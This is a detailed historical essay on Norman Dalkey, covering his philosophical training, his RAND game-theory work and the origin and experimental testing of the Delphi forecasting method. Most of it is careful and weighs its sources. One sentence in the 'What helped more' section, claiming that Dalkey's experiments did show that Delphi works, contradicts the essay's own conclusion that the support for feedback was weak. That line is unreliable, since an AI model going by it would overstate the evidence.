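# Norman Dalkey: Philosopher at RAND, Co-inventor of the Delphi Method, Later Researcher at UCLA

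## Who was Norman Dalkey, and how did a philosopher come to work at RAND?

Norman Crolee Dalkey (born 1915) was an American philosopher who worked on prediction, game theory and reasoning under uncertainty, first at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, and later at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). People who know his name mostly know it from the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion that he devised at RAND with the German-born logician Olaf Helmer. As Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, described it, the members of a panel give their opinions without their names attached, the organisers return a statistical summary, the panel answers again over several rounds, and a statistic stands as the opinion of the group. A photograph from RAND's archives, INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, shows him supervising one of the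 trials, with the participants in separate cubicles. (INFORMS is the American professional society for operations research.)

The few accounts of Dalkey's life are short. Most of what follows comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who worked in the same group at RAND from 1954 to 1956 and later wrote two overlapping accounts of it, Rescher (2005), in *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy*, and Rescher (2006), in *The Berlin School of Logical Empiricism and Its Legacy*. But Rescher was careless with dates. The 2005 book gives the dates of another RAND logician, J. C. C. McKinsey, as 1908 to 1954 on one page and 1912 to 1951 on another.

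### A student of Carnap and Reichenbach

Dalkey came from Santa Clara, California, and in 1939–40 he was a graduate student in philosophy at the University of Chicago. His main teacher there was Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist. The movement grew up between the wars around two groups, one in Vienna and one in Berlin, which Milkov calls allied schools in *The Berlin Group and the Vienna Circle*. Its members rejected traditional metaphysics, took natural science as the model for all serious knowledge, and wanted philosophers to argue with the exactness of formal logic. The rise of Nazism scattered them. By the end of the 1930s the centre of the movement had shifted to the United States, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism*. Carnap had been in Chicago since 1936.

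In his 2006 memoir, Rescher adds that Carnap's research assistants, Carl Hempel and Olaf Helmer, helped supervise Dalkey in Chicago. That is hard to square with the rest of Rescher's chronology, in which Helmer taught mathematics at Urbana from 1938 to 1941 and Hempel settled in New York in 1939. The 2005 version is more modest and more believable. In it, Dalkey worked largely under Carnap and got to know Helmer, who had recently stopped being Carnap's assistant. Either way, Dalkey met Helmer, his future collaborator, about eight years before they were colleagues.

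In 1940 Dalkey moved to UCLA, as did his friend and fellow student Abraham Kaplan. Hans Reichenbach, the central figure of the Berlin group, had held a chair there since 1938. Reichenbach had started out in physics and mathematics, attended Einstein's lectures in Berlin, and left Germany for Istanbul in 1933. Much of his philosophy dealt with probability and induction, or how a limited record of past cases can support an estimate about unseen ones. Kaplan later wrote that Reichenbach wanted people to look to "the logic of science for a guide to belief and action." Rescher counts about twenty graduate students whom Reichenbach mentored at UCLA, but places only three firmly within the Berlin School: Dalkey, and Hilary Putnam and Wesley Salmon, who both became well-known professors of philosophy.

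Dalkey received his doctorate in 1942 with a thesis under Reichenbach called "The Plurality of Language Structure" (Rescher's 2005 text has "Structures"). Judging by its title, the thesis was about language, a subject as close to Carnap's interests as to Reichenbach's work on probability. Dalkey then served in the military and did some teaching at UCLA before joining RAND's Mathematics Division in 1948.

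The name of that division may be why reference works often list him as a mathematician. *Dalkey, Norman, 1915-*, his record in VIAF, an international file of library catalogue entries, includes the French label "mathématicien américain". The label fairly describes his post and much of his work, but his only documented degree is the doctorate in philosophy. Rescher mentions Helmer's doctorate in mathematics and his own bachelor's degree in the subject, but no mathematics degree for Dalkey.

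### Why RAND hired logicians

RAND began in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, under a contract to help the Army Air Forces plan future weapons. Frank Collbohm, the Douglas engineer who had organised it, made it a separate corporation in 1948 (INFORMS, *RAND Slideshow*), the year Dalkey arrived. It had departments like a university's, including mathematics, physics, economics and psychology. *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, in Invention & Technology, describes the mixing of disciplines as RAND's most unusual feature. In *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), a collection of reminiscences by former employees, the engineer Ed Barlow recalls that researchers could choose their own topics and that Collbohm refused to let the Air Force dictate what to study or what to conclude.

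John Williams, the first head of the Mathematics Division, used this freedom to hire people with no obvious military skill. He was greatly impressed by the mathematician John von Neumann, a RAND consultant whose interests included game theory and mathematical logic, so he hired game theorists and a few logicians. Rescher counts six logicians in the 1950s: McKinsey, Helmer, Dalkey, Frederick Thompson, Albert Wohlstetter and himself. He compares Williams's hiring to buying lottery tickets. Nobody could tell which clever recruit would produce something major, so it made sense to hire many and accept that most would not.

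Personal connections also helped bring Dalkey to RAND. Helmer, who had begun his own doctorate under Reichenbach in Berlin, had come there with Williams in 1946, and Dalkey spent his first years at RAND in Helmer's group. Rescher credits Helmer with bringing in Wohlstetter and making it possible for Rescher himself to join. He doesn't say who recruited Dalkey, but Helmer is the obvious candidate.

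Dalkey's training also suited the job. The Air Force wanted estimates about unbuilt weapons and a war that had not been fought. Analysts had no statistics to extrapolate from and no settled theory to apply, so they had to decide how far scattered evidence and informed opinion could support a prediction. Reichenbach's students had encountered that problem in philosophy. Dalkey's early work at RAND was on prediction, including Delphi, and on induction and the handling of information.

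One surviving recollection of Dalkey as a newcomer comes from Bob Holliday, an engineer who started in February 1949. Holliday spent his first months in the area where new employees waited for security clearance, which could take half a year. In Digby's collection, he remembers a "philosopher-mathematician" there, whose name he spells Dalke. The man claimed to be one of only three people in the world who really understood *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. Holliday told the story 45 years later, so the wording may not be exact, but the date is consistent with Dalkey being hired in 1948.

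### The 1953 paper on information in games

At least two RAND logicians besides McKinsey, Dalkey and Thompson, worked on game theory. This counts against Rescher's account, which says that RAND might have hoped its logicians would help the game theorists with their problems, but that only McKinsey did. Dalkey's paper "Equivalence of Information Patterns and Essentially Determinate Games" appeared in 1953 in the second volume of *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, a Princeton series that printed much of the field's founding work. The same volume contains Harold Kuhn's paper on games as trees and Lloyd Shapley's on the value of a game. VIAF dates a separate version of Dalkey's paper to about 1952. Thompson wrote a RAND memorandum in 1952 on when two games in tree form are equivalent.

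The paper is about what players know when they move. Game theorists draw a game as a tree, where each branching point is a position at which a player must choose and each path ends in a payoff. Often a player cannot tell which of several positions the game has reached, because an opponent's move was hidden. These positions form an information set. An information pattern is the complete list of such sets for all the players, so it specifies who knows what at every point. The same tree can have different information patterns.

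In a simple game, Ann lays a coin heads or tails and Ben then calls heads or tails. Ben wins a dollar from Ann if his call matches the coin and loses a dollar to her otherwise. If Ben can see the coin, he can always win by calling what he sees, and neither player has any reason to act at random. If Ann covers the coin, one of them would do better by switching, whatever fixed choices they settle on. The only stable arrangement is for both to randomise evenly, and on average neither gains. The game tree and the payoffs are the same in both versions, and only the information pattern differs.

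A fixed plan of this kind, with one choice for every information set, is a pure strategy. Game theorists already knew that games of perfect information, such as chess, in which every player sees every earlier move, always have a solution in pure strategies. Dalkey asked which other patterns of information guarantee one. He called a game essentially determinate if it has a solution in pure strategies whatever payoffs are assigned to the ends of the tree. The game with the covered coin fails this test because, although some payoffs would give it a pure solution (if Ben won on every call of heads, he would call heads), the matching payoffs do not.

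The guarantee requires slightly less than perfect information, because some ignorance is harmless. Suppose Ben can again see the coin, and Ann makes another choice between two actions after his call. She hears the call but has forgotten how she laid the coin, so her information is imperfect because she can't tell which of two positions she is in after each call. But her pure strategy already fixes how she lays the coin, so only one of those positions can arise while she follows it.

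The forgetful Ann has two ways to lay the coin and two possible responses to each of Ben's two calls, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. If someone reminds her how she laid the coin, she can distinguish four positions at her last move, and the number rises to 2 × 2⁴ = 32. But if she lays heads, she never uses her instructions for the two positions that follow tails, and vice versa. The 32 strategies therefore fall into eight groups of four, and all the strategies in a group lead to the same result whatever Ben does. The two information patterns are equivalent in the sense that the reminder gives Ann nothing she can use.

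Dalkey added all such useless reminders. He split every information set that hides only something the player's own strategy has already settled, and continued until no further split was possible. He called this inflating the pattern. For games without chance moves, the main result is that a game is essentially determinate exactly when the fully inflated pattern is one of perfect information. Ann's forgetful game meets this condition, but the game with the covered coin does not, because Ben can't see another player's choice, and no strategy of his own can settle it.

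An analyst can therefore tell from the information pattern alone, before putting a value on any outcome, whether the players might ever need to randomise. The result was pure theory, and there is no sign that it changed a military plan. Game theorists were still studying the subject thirty years later, when Dubey and Kaneko (1983), in *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games*, examined how the pattern of information affects a game's equilibria, the sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.

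### Models of war

Rescher describes a gulf between this kind of theory, which dealt with small, exactly specified contests, and the war games RAND ran for the Air Force, which dealt with whole campaigns. Some of Dalkey's work in the 1960s fell between the two. He published "Solvable Nuclear War Models" in the journal *Management Science* in 1965 and wrote the chapter on simulation for a RAND textbook of systems analysis published in 1968. A war simulation follows events step by step from one set of assumptions, and the analyst has to run it again for every change. A solvable model leaves out most of the detail so that the analyst can work out the best strategies directly.

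He did not regard this as separate from expert opinion. *Group Judgment Technology*, an early-1970s project plan that names him as leader, describes a range of techniques from simple polls of experts to simulation and gaming exercises.

### When he left RAND, and when he died

Sources disagree about when Dalkey left RAND. Rescher writes that he was the only one of the logicians to spend his whole career there, retiring in 1983, but other documents place him elsewhere well before then. *Group Judgment Technology* is undated, but its references to recent events suggest it was written in about 1971 or 1972. It plans work at CCBS, with money from the Defense Department's research agency ARPA and Gerald Shure as principal investigator. The initials match the Center for Computer-Based Behavioral Studies, which Shure ran at UCLA. The plan refers to RAND as a place where earlier experiments were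 done. In 1977 UCLA's School of Engineering issued a report by Dalkey on group decision making, and more UCLA reports followed.

Dalkey's main work had therefore probably moved to UCLA by the mid-1970s, and perhaps several years earlier. Rescher may still be at least partly right, since Dalkey could have kept a part-time or consulting post at RAND and formally retired from it in 1983. No document found so far establishes when he left or on what terms.

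His death is no better documented. In the 2006 memoir, Rescher's list of Berlin School members gives Dalkey's dates as 1915–2003, but a biographical paragraph a few pages later says he still lives in Pacific Palisades, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Rescher probably corrected the list and forgot the paragraph, which repeats his 2005 text almost word for word. But that earlier text, which he gave as a lecture at RAND in May 2005 with Helmer's help on the facts, also describes Dalkey as alive. If that was correct, Dalkey did not die in 2003, or in 2004, the other year given for his death.

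## How did the first Delphi exercise work, and who invented the method?

Much of the advice that governments and companies pay for is opinion. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, a paper for a symposium on long-range forecasting, offered a practical sign of opinion rather than an exact definition: several equally competent people are likely to answer the same question differently. The decision-maker must then deal with the conflicting answers. Picking one adviser, perhaps a friend or a famous name, hides the disagreement without resolving it. The usual alternative is to put the advisers in a room and ask for a joint opinion.

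Dalkey thought committees had three main faults. The member who talks most tends to sway the outcome, and psychologists had found no significant link between members' influence and their competence on the problem. Much of the talk is irrelevant or redundant, which Dalkey called noise. Members also feel pressure to compromise. On this point, *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) cites the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose experiments showed that people sometimes go along with a group's plainly wrong judgment about the length of a line.

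### How the method answers the faults of committees

Delphi uses anonymity to limit the influence of dominant talkers. The organisers question each participant privately, usually on paper, so a confident manner or a senior post carries no weight of its own. Helmer and Rescher thought anonymity also lets participants change their minds without the embarrassment of abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. Their RAND colleague Brown (1968) quotes this passage at length in *Delphi Process*.

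Controlled feedback is meant to reduce noise. Participants never talk to each other directly. Between rounds, the organisers send them summaries that leave out digressions and sometimes include the reasons behind the answers. This gives the organisers a good deal of power, since they decide what counts as a digression.

To reduce the pressure to conform, Dalkey used a statistic as the group response instead of asking the participants to agree, and he expected them still to differ at the end. He found that the median, the middle answer, was the most useful statistic for numerical questions. If seven people estimate a quantity at 50, 100, 150, 200, 400, 1,000 and 5,000, the median is 200, while the average is about 986 because the estimate of 5,000 pulls it up. The median is also at least as close to the true value as four of the seven estimates, which are those of 200 or less if the true value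 is above 200 and those of 200 or more if it is below.

The median of a group's answers is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. Dalkey called this a tautology and paired it with a less encouraging one, that a group has at least as much misinformation as any of its members.

The features do not match the faults perfectly. A participant who receives the median learns where the majority stands, even without knowing who belongs to it. In the typical exercise Dalkey described, the organisers also ask people whose answers are far from the median to justify them, so staying near the middle is less work. Dalkey listed social pressure, rethinking and the exchange of information as three causes of the convergence he saw between rounds, and said he could not yet tell how much each contributed.

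By the 1960s RAND had a fairly standard form of the procedure, which Brown illustrates with the question of how many people would be alive in 2000. On the first questionnaire each expert gives a figure and a self-rating from 1 to 4, with 1 for the questions they feel most competent to answer. The organisers work out the median and the lower and upper quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers, and send these to the experts. On the second questionnaire the experts may revise their figures and must give reasons. Experts with low estimates mentioned birth control and rising prosperity, while those with high estimates mentioned better medicine and farming.

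The third questionnaire presents these reasons and asks the experts which ones they find unconvincing, and why. The fourth presents the counter-arguments and asks for a final figure. The median of these figures is the group response.

### The bombing exercise

The first exercise was meant to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American industry. It probably took place in 1951, not 1953 as Dalkey later said. Dayé (2020) gives the earlier date in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, a history that draws on RAND's archives and interviews with people who worked there. *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, from the German technology site heise online, dates the original report to November 1951 and gives its title as "The Use of Experts for the Estimation of Bombing Requirements".

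The seven panel members were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They had to choose the best set of industrial targets for the attacker and estimate how many bombs it would take to reduce munitions output by a prescribed amount.

The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. After the first, the organisers interviewed each expert, who had to reconstruct the reasoning behind their estimate and break the total down by industry. The organisers held more interviews after the third questionnaire to clear up ambiguities. This made the procedure more personal than the later standard form. The experts did not confront one another, but the organisers could have influenced them during the interviews without meaning to.

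The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. Brown puts the ratio in the last round at about 3 to 1, but the final range in heise online's article is 167 to 360 bombs, or about 2 to 1. Brown and heise online may be reporting different figures, since Dayé's tables list both final and "corrected final" estimates. Most likely, the experts' own last answers differed by a factor of about three, and Dalkey and Helmer's corrections then narrowed the gap. If so, part of the final agreement came from the organisers.

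Even the experts' convergence is hard to interpret, because they agreed much more closely on the number of bombs than on the targets. According to Brown, their target systems were quite distinct, and only the steel industry appeared in all of them. Two experts who both say 250 bombs but would destroy different industries do not share a view of the problem. Their totals may be close partly by coincidence, or because each knew what the others had said.

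There was also no way to check whether 250, or any other number, was right. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that for questions of this kind, all one can say is that opinions do converge. The exercise had no comparison group of experts who answered repeatedly without feedback. RAND staff later ran a test with such a group, using almanac questions (factual questions with checkable numerical answers). On most questions, its members converged about as much as those who had received feedback. Some of the changes in the experts' answers in the bombing exercise may likewise have come from thinking again.

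Dalkey also valued the exercise for what he described as one of its best by-products, "the skeleton of a model which was later fleshed out in great detail". The interviews help explain how this model emerged, because an expert who has to say how a total divides among industries, and why, must set out the steps from bombs to damage to lost production. The organisers could compare the experts' steps and assemble a common structure from them.

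This was part of Dalkey's answer to people who saw Delphi as a way to supply numbers to a formal model. He sometimes found that view appealing, but thought it must be incomplete, because a field that lacks data usually lacks a model too. He considered Delphi one of the most efficient ways he knew to uncover the unstated models behind people's opinions.

Outsiders could not read about the experiment for a decade. RAND released a version in 1962, and *Management Science* published it in 1963 as Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Secrecy almost certainly explains the delay. In its catalogue entry for the paper, RAND describes the released version as an "unrestricted abridgement and revision" of an earlier report. In the early 1950s, RAND would hardly have released an estimate of how many bombs it would take to disable American industry,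 with a discussion of which factories to hit.

### Who contributed what

RAND had studied combined predictions before Dalkey and Helmer's exercise. Dayé describes a 1948 study that Abraham Kaplan, Dalkey's friend from Chicago and UCLA, published in 1950 with A. L. Skogstad and M. A. Girshick. Delphi's developers regarded it as a precursor. According to Dalkey, this early work dealt mainly with the statistical treatment of individual opinions. The researchers found that the precision and definiteness of a short-term prediction gave some indication of whether it would succeed, and that people who scored higher on a standard test of background knowledge predicted slightly better. Both effects largely disappeared when the researchers combined individual estimates into group predictions.

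Dalkey and Helmer added what Dalkey called "iteration with controlled feedback". The earlier researchers had collected opinions and combined them. Dalkey and Helmer sent the results back to the experts and asked again, so that they could influence one another without meeting. Dayé, writing as a historian, likewise identifies controlled interaction between experts as RAND's contribution, since others had already used expert opinion for prediction. He also notes that the 1948 study only required experts to state what would happen, whereas the bombing exercise required judgments based on evidence.

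Rescher came to RAND in 1954, too late for the bombing exercise. The basic Delphi procedure was already about three years old, so it can't have come from his work with Helmer and Dalkey, although he writes in his 2006 memoir that their collaboration in those years "resulted in" the Delphi process. He did contribute to the method's philosophical defence, which he and Helmer published in 1959 as "On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences".

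Helmer and Rescher argued that people can make useful predictions even in fields such as economics and politics, where the known regularities are loose and have exceptions, because prediction demands less than explanation. Explaining an event requires good grounds for thinking that it had to happen, or very probably would, while a forecaster only has to show that one outcome is more credible than the alternatives. Experts can help with this even when they cannot state a theory, because they know many background facts and have a trained sense of which ones matter. Helmer and Rescher concluded that an expert's probability estimate can itself count as evidence if the expert has a good record of such estimates.

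That condition is easiest to meet where experts make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. It is much harder to meet when predicting a nuclear war or the state of technology in fifty years. Dayé also makes the more general objection that the method is circular, because officials asked experts for a reliable way to predict the future and the experts proposed asking experts. He is surprised that hardly anyone at RAND noticed this. The objection has some force, but it does not refute the method, since the circularity does no harm if someone tests the experts' answers against known facts. By 1959 RAND had not yet done this for Delphi.

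Bernice Brown helped begin that testing. In 1964 she and Helmer reported the almanac-question experiment with the comparison group, and her 1968 article explained the method to manufacturing engineers. She was therefore one of the people who developed Delphi, but she has no documented part in the 1951 exercise.

The method became known through a long-range forecast that Helmer published in 1964 with Theodore Gordon, an aerospace engineer. They recruited six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population growth, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and together the panels judged more than 200 items about the world 25 to 50 years ahead. The more sober results included the suggestion that automation might cause serious social upheaval. More adventurously, the panels thought it likely that weapons would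 emerge that worked by psychological or biological means, without killing people or destroying property.

Dalkey said this study greatly increased interest in Delphi, and noted that it coincided with a surge of interest in long-range forecasting generally. He was less impressed by the subject matter, which he placed "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse". Dayé makes the related criticism that the panels went back to giving bare predictions, despite Helmer and Rescher's efforts to justify something better.

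### Why accounts of the invention differ

The Gordon–Helmer forecast is probably one reason why Helmer's name is more closely tied to Delphi than Dalkey's. Another is that Helmer left RAND in 1968 to help found the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, and later held a chair in "futuristics" at the University of Southern California. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* credits Helmer alone and dates the technique to the late 1950s, several years too late. According to heise online, Dalkey was Helmer's assistant. Dalkey did belong to Helmer's group in his first years at RAND, but he also co-wrote the founding paper.

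Other accounts spread the credit more widely. INFORMS names Helmer, Dalkey "and others", and Dayé lists Helmer, Dalkey and Rescher as the chief logicians involved. Dewar and Friel's encyclopedia entry, *Delphi method* (2001), traces the method to RAND studies of decision-making that began in 1948, but treats the 1963 paper as the seminal work. *Strategic equity compensation*, a 2026 paper on company share awards, credits Kaplan with the basic concept and Dalkey, Helmer and Gordon with refining it. It also calls the Defense Department's use of Delphi to predict nuclear damage the decisive moment in the method's spread. But the bombing study was not made public for ten years, and Dalkey wrote in 1967 that he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision.

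Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "the method". Kaplan and his colleagues were earlier in combining experts' predictions statistically, but the best evidence suggests that Dalkey and Helmer jointly invented the use of anonymous rounds with controlled feedback. The evidence includes Dalkey's own statement, though he had a stake in the question, and the paper he and Helmer wrote together, which *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* identifies as the first peer-reviewed journal article on the subject. Dalkey is listed first on that paper, but the names are in alphabetical order. No surviving account shows which of the two first thought of sending the answers back.

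The name comes from "Project Delphi", RAND's internal label for the series of experiments, after the Greek oracle. Dalkey called it "somewhat misleading", because there was little oracular about the methods. His procedure gave the decision-maker a median, the spread of opinion around it and, if the organisers had asked for them, the arguments on each side, whereas a visitor to the oracle received a single priestess's pronouncement with no reasons or measure of doubt.

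## Did Dalkey's experiments show that Delphi works?

Dalkey's experiments gave good support to taking the median of many separate estimates, the simplest part of Delphi. They gave weaker support to sending the results back and asking again, the part he and Helmer had added.

The main series of experiments began at RAND in the spring of 1968, with a team that included Bernice Brown, Samuel Cochran and Helmer. The participants were paid students, mostly from UCLA. In a typical experiment they answered 20 almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965 or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey wanted questions that students could not answer from memory but could estimate from what else they knew. Between rounds the students received the median and quartiles of the group's previous answers.

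In the summary of his 1969 report, Dalkey counts ten experiments, 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, and about 13,000 answers to about 350 questions. In the main text, he counts eleven experiments and nearly 5,000 answers per round to about 300 questions. The two answer totals could both be right if most experiments had two or three rounds. The extra experiment may be one from the summer of 1967, which the report includes although its groups had only five members. Dalkey's central result, from the main text, covers eleven groups, or 220 cases if each group answered the usual 20 questions.

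First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured error as a ratio. He divided the group's median by the true answer, took the natural logarithm and ignored the sign. If the true answer is 1,000, medians of 500 and 2,000 both have an error of 0.69, because each is off by a factor of two. An error of 1 means being off by a factor of about 2.7.

Dalkey also drew artificial groups of different sizes at random from the pool of answers. The average error of the median was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. The medians of two separate groups also agreed more closely when the groups were larger, and neither effect depended on feedback.

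### Feedback or second thoughts?

After feedback, the median became more accurate in 89 cases, stayed the same in 80 and became less accurate in 51. None of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. If improvement and deterioration had been equally likely, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than 1 per cent.

The gains were small, however. Dalkey and Brown's *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971) reports that the average error of the 1968 control groups was 1.04 in the first round and 1.00 in the second. This means a typical median was off by a factor of about 2.8 in the first round and about 2.7 in the second.

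It is also unclear how much of this small gain came from feedback, since people who answer a question twice may improve by thinking again. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (Olaf Helmer) had already tested this possibility in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (1964). They gave 20 almanac questions to 23 people, who received feedback, and to a control group of 11, who did not. In the second round, the control group had to reassess its answers without being reminded what they were.

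Dalkey reported that the control group's second-round answers were as accurate as those of the group that received feedback, even though the control group had fewer than half as many members, which should have been a handicap. Feedback did make the answers converge more consistently. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second-round answers fell within the first-round range on all 20 questions, compared with only 13 in the control group.

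Dalkey returned to the problem in 1968 with two groups that answered twice without feedback. One group waited a day between answers and the other waited half an hour. Both then received the usual feedback and answered a third time. Another group received feedback from the start. Each group answered 20 questions, and the table shows the number on which its median improved or worsened.

| Group and step | Better | Same | Worse |
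|---|---|---|---|
| Day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Same group, then feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Half-hour wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Same group, then feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Feedback from the start, second round | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Dalkey concluded that the groups stayed the same or got worse without feedback, and definitely improved once they received it. The first claim is correct, but only the group that waited half an hour improved with feedback. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance. His results and the 1964 experiment leave open whether feedback improves accuracy more than a second attempt does.

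### Holdouts and swingers

Feedback could have improved the group response even if many participants only moved towards the majority. Dalkey divided participants into holdouts, who kept their first estimate of a given quantity, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts tended to start closer to both the median and the truth.

Dalkey's analysis used geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by ratios. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose the true answer is 1,000, half the group are holdouts with a mean of 800, and the other half are swingers with a mean of 200. The group's mean is then 400. The organisers report a figure near 400, the swingers move up to it, and the holdouts keep their estimates. The new group mean is the square root of 800 × 400, or about 566, which is closer to the truth even though no one has learned anything about the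 subject.

The group improves only if the holdouts are the better estimators. If the truth were 100, the same movement from 400 to 566 would take the group further from it. The swingers also have to move by different amounts from the holdouts. If everyone adopted the median, they would all agree, but the median would not change.

This model explains only part of what Dalkey saw. In the example, the holdouts at 800 are still closer to the truth than the group at 566, and they would stay closer however often the swingers moved to the group mean. In the experiments, though, the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases in the first round and 125 in the second. Dalkey also found that, among people whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He described two forces acting on each participant, a strong pull towards the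 median and a weak pull towards the true answer. The second pull suggested that participants had relevant knowledge they had not used in the first round, but he could not say how feedback brought it out.

### Agreement that outran accuracy

Dalkey found that agreement among a group's members was only a weak sign that their answer to a single question was accurate. The correlation between the spread of the first-round answers and the error of the median was 0.26, so spread accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in error. But when he averaged the errors of questions with a similar spread, the averages rose almost in a straight line as the spread increased. A wide spread is therefore still a useful warning across a large set of questions.

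Feedback brought the answers much closer together but made them only slightly more accurate, so a given amount of agreement in the second round went with a larger error than the same amount in the first. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. If the spread halves while the error falls by 5 per cent, the ratio of error to spread becomes 1.9 times as large. In a later experiment by Dalkey and Brown, this ratio rose on 29 of 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. The panel's first answers, given before anyone has seen the median, are therefore a better guide for a decision-maker who wants to know how uncertain the panel is.

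Dalkey hoped that participants' revised answers would still move toward the truth but be drawn less toward the group's median. With Brown and Cochran, he tried telling each participant only where their own answer ranked in the group, so that they had no central figure to aim at. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) reported that this worked no better than giving participants the median and quartiles.

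### Was it better than a discussion?

Dalkey first compared questionnaires with discussion in the summer of 1967. He expected a well-organised discussion to do better because people can exchange more information in person. Ten graduate students working at RAND formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten almanac questions by questionnaire and ten by discussion. In the discussions a randomly chosen leader listed what the group knew on a blackboard, and the group worked out several ways of reaching an answer before settling on one.

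The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of the 20 questions. A fair coin tossed 20 times would land heads at least 13 times about one time in eight, so the result proves little on its own. Dalkey added that the median of anonymous guesses before the discussion would have been more accurate than the group's consensus afterwards. That favours pooling separate estimates over discussion, but it does not show any benefit from repeated rounds. The questionnaire answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth and final one.

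In another experiment, 23 people gave estimates, received feedback and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before answering a third time. Feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while discussion improved nine and worsened eight. The discussion always came last, so by then the group may already have used most of what it knew.

The most favourable comparison came from Robert Campbell's 1966 doctoral thesis at UCLA. Campbell randomly divided each of two graduate seminars in business forecasting into a Delphi group and a group that could communicate freely. The groups forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966, and the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 and less accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the forecasts in person. By Dalkey's account, discussion made most of the Delphi groups' forecasts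 worse but improved most of the other groups' forecasts.

In *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND, Sackman (1974) objected that Campbell's discussion groups had no leaders and had to work to a rigid timetable. Dalkey, however, described the groups as free to use whatever methods they liked. Sackman also pointed out that the 16 series were partly related, so they were not 16 independent tests, and that Campbell had not checked whether simply extending past trends would have done as well. He cited a 1970 study by Farquhar in which a face-to-face group did substantially better than a Delphi group at a complex software estimate.

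*Group Judgment Technology*, a paper from Dalkey's own project in the early 1970s, describes Delphi's advantage over discussion in the RAND experiments of 1967–68 as "slight".

### What helped more

Dalkey found, using a control group, that collecting and circulating participants' reasons, as in RAND's standard procedure, did not make their answers more accurate. Sharing reasons seems the most obvious way for a panel to learn something, but Dalkey noted that the reasons were only further opinions and that hard facts might have a different effect.

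Dalkey's experiments did show that Delphi works. When Dalkey, Brown and Cochran added a relevant fact to the usual feedback, accuracy increased significantly and participants changed more of their answers. According to Dalkey and Brown's report, the average error of the 1969 groups that received such a fact fell from 1.28 to 0.81, which means their medians went from being off by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of about 2.2. The control groups' error fell only from 1.20 to 1.14.

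A statistical correction also looked more promising than feedback. The students tended to underestimate large or uncertain quantities, so the project tried replacing the median with the 63rd percentile, the figure that 63 per cent of the answers fall below. According to *Group Judgment Technology*, this reduced the average error by about 30 per cent. But the researchers had derived the correction from earlier answers of the same kind, and it would increase the error for any panel that tends to overestimate.

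In 1967 Dalkey reported that members who rated themselves more confident usually did slightly better than the group as a whole, but in the 1968 experiments they never did. The group's average self-rating was more useful, because errors tended to be smaller on questions where people felt more competent. On questions with both a high average rating and a narrow spread, the median was off by only about 15 per cent.

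In *The Delphi Method, III* (1969), Dalkey, Brown and Cochran again tried to use self-ratings to pick out a more accurate subgroup, and this time they found significant improvements. Sackman thought the result depended on arbitrary rules, such as requiring at least seven people in both the high-rating and low-rating subgroups, which excluded many cases. His doubt is reasonable given the earlier failures.

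### Do students answering almanac questions stand for experts?

Sackman complained more broadly that success with almanac questions is little evidence that Delphi works for long-range forecasting. The number of telephones in Africa is already a fact when someone estimates it, but a forecast may depend on events that no one has considered.

Dalkey and Brown had tried to narrow this gap. In May 1969 they asked 151 UCLA students to forecast events up to about six months ahead, including how many votes Georges Pompidou would receive in the French presidential election and how many aircraft would be hijacked to Cuba that summer. They later found satisfactory answers to 32 of the 40 questions. Four groups had answered each question, which made 128 cases. After feedback, the median improved in 45 cases, stayed the same in 69 and worsened in 14. Of the medians that changed, 76 per cent improved,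 compared with 60 per cent in a set of almanac questions.

The comparison also revealed a problem with the almanac results. When the first median was too low, it improved on 78 questions and got worse on 32. When it was too high, it improved on only 10 and got worse on 28. The simplest explanation is that medians tended to rise in the second round whether they had started too low or too high. Because most had started too low, a general rise would have improved the overall results even if no one had learned anything from the feedback. The forecasts did not have this pattern. Medians that were too low improved in 31 cases and got worse in 10, while those too high improved in 14 and got worse in 4. Dalkey and Brown could not explain the difference.

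The forecasts are therefore better evidence for Delphi than the almanac questions. But every group received feedback, so the experiment could not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking again. The participants were also students forecasting events a few months away. The weak tendency for answers to move towards the truth, which Dalkey found in 1968, presumably depended on what the group already knew, and a panel asked about technology in fifty years may know very little that is relevant.

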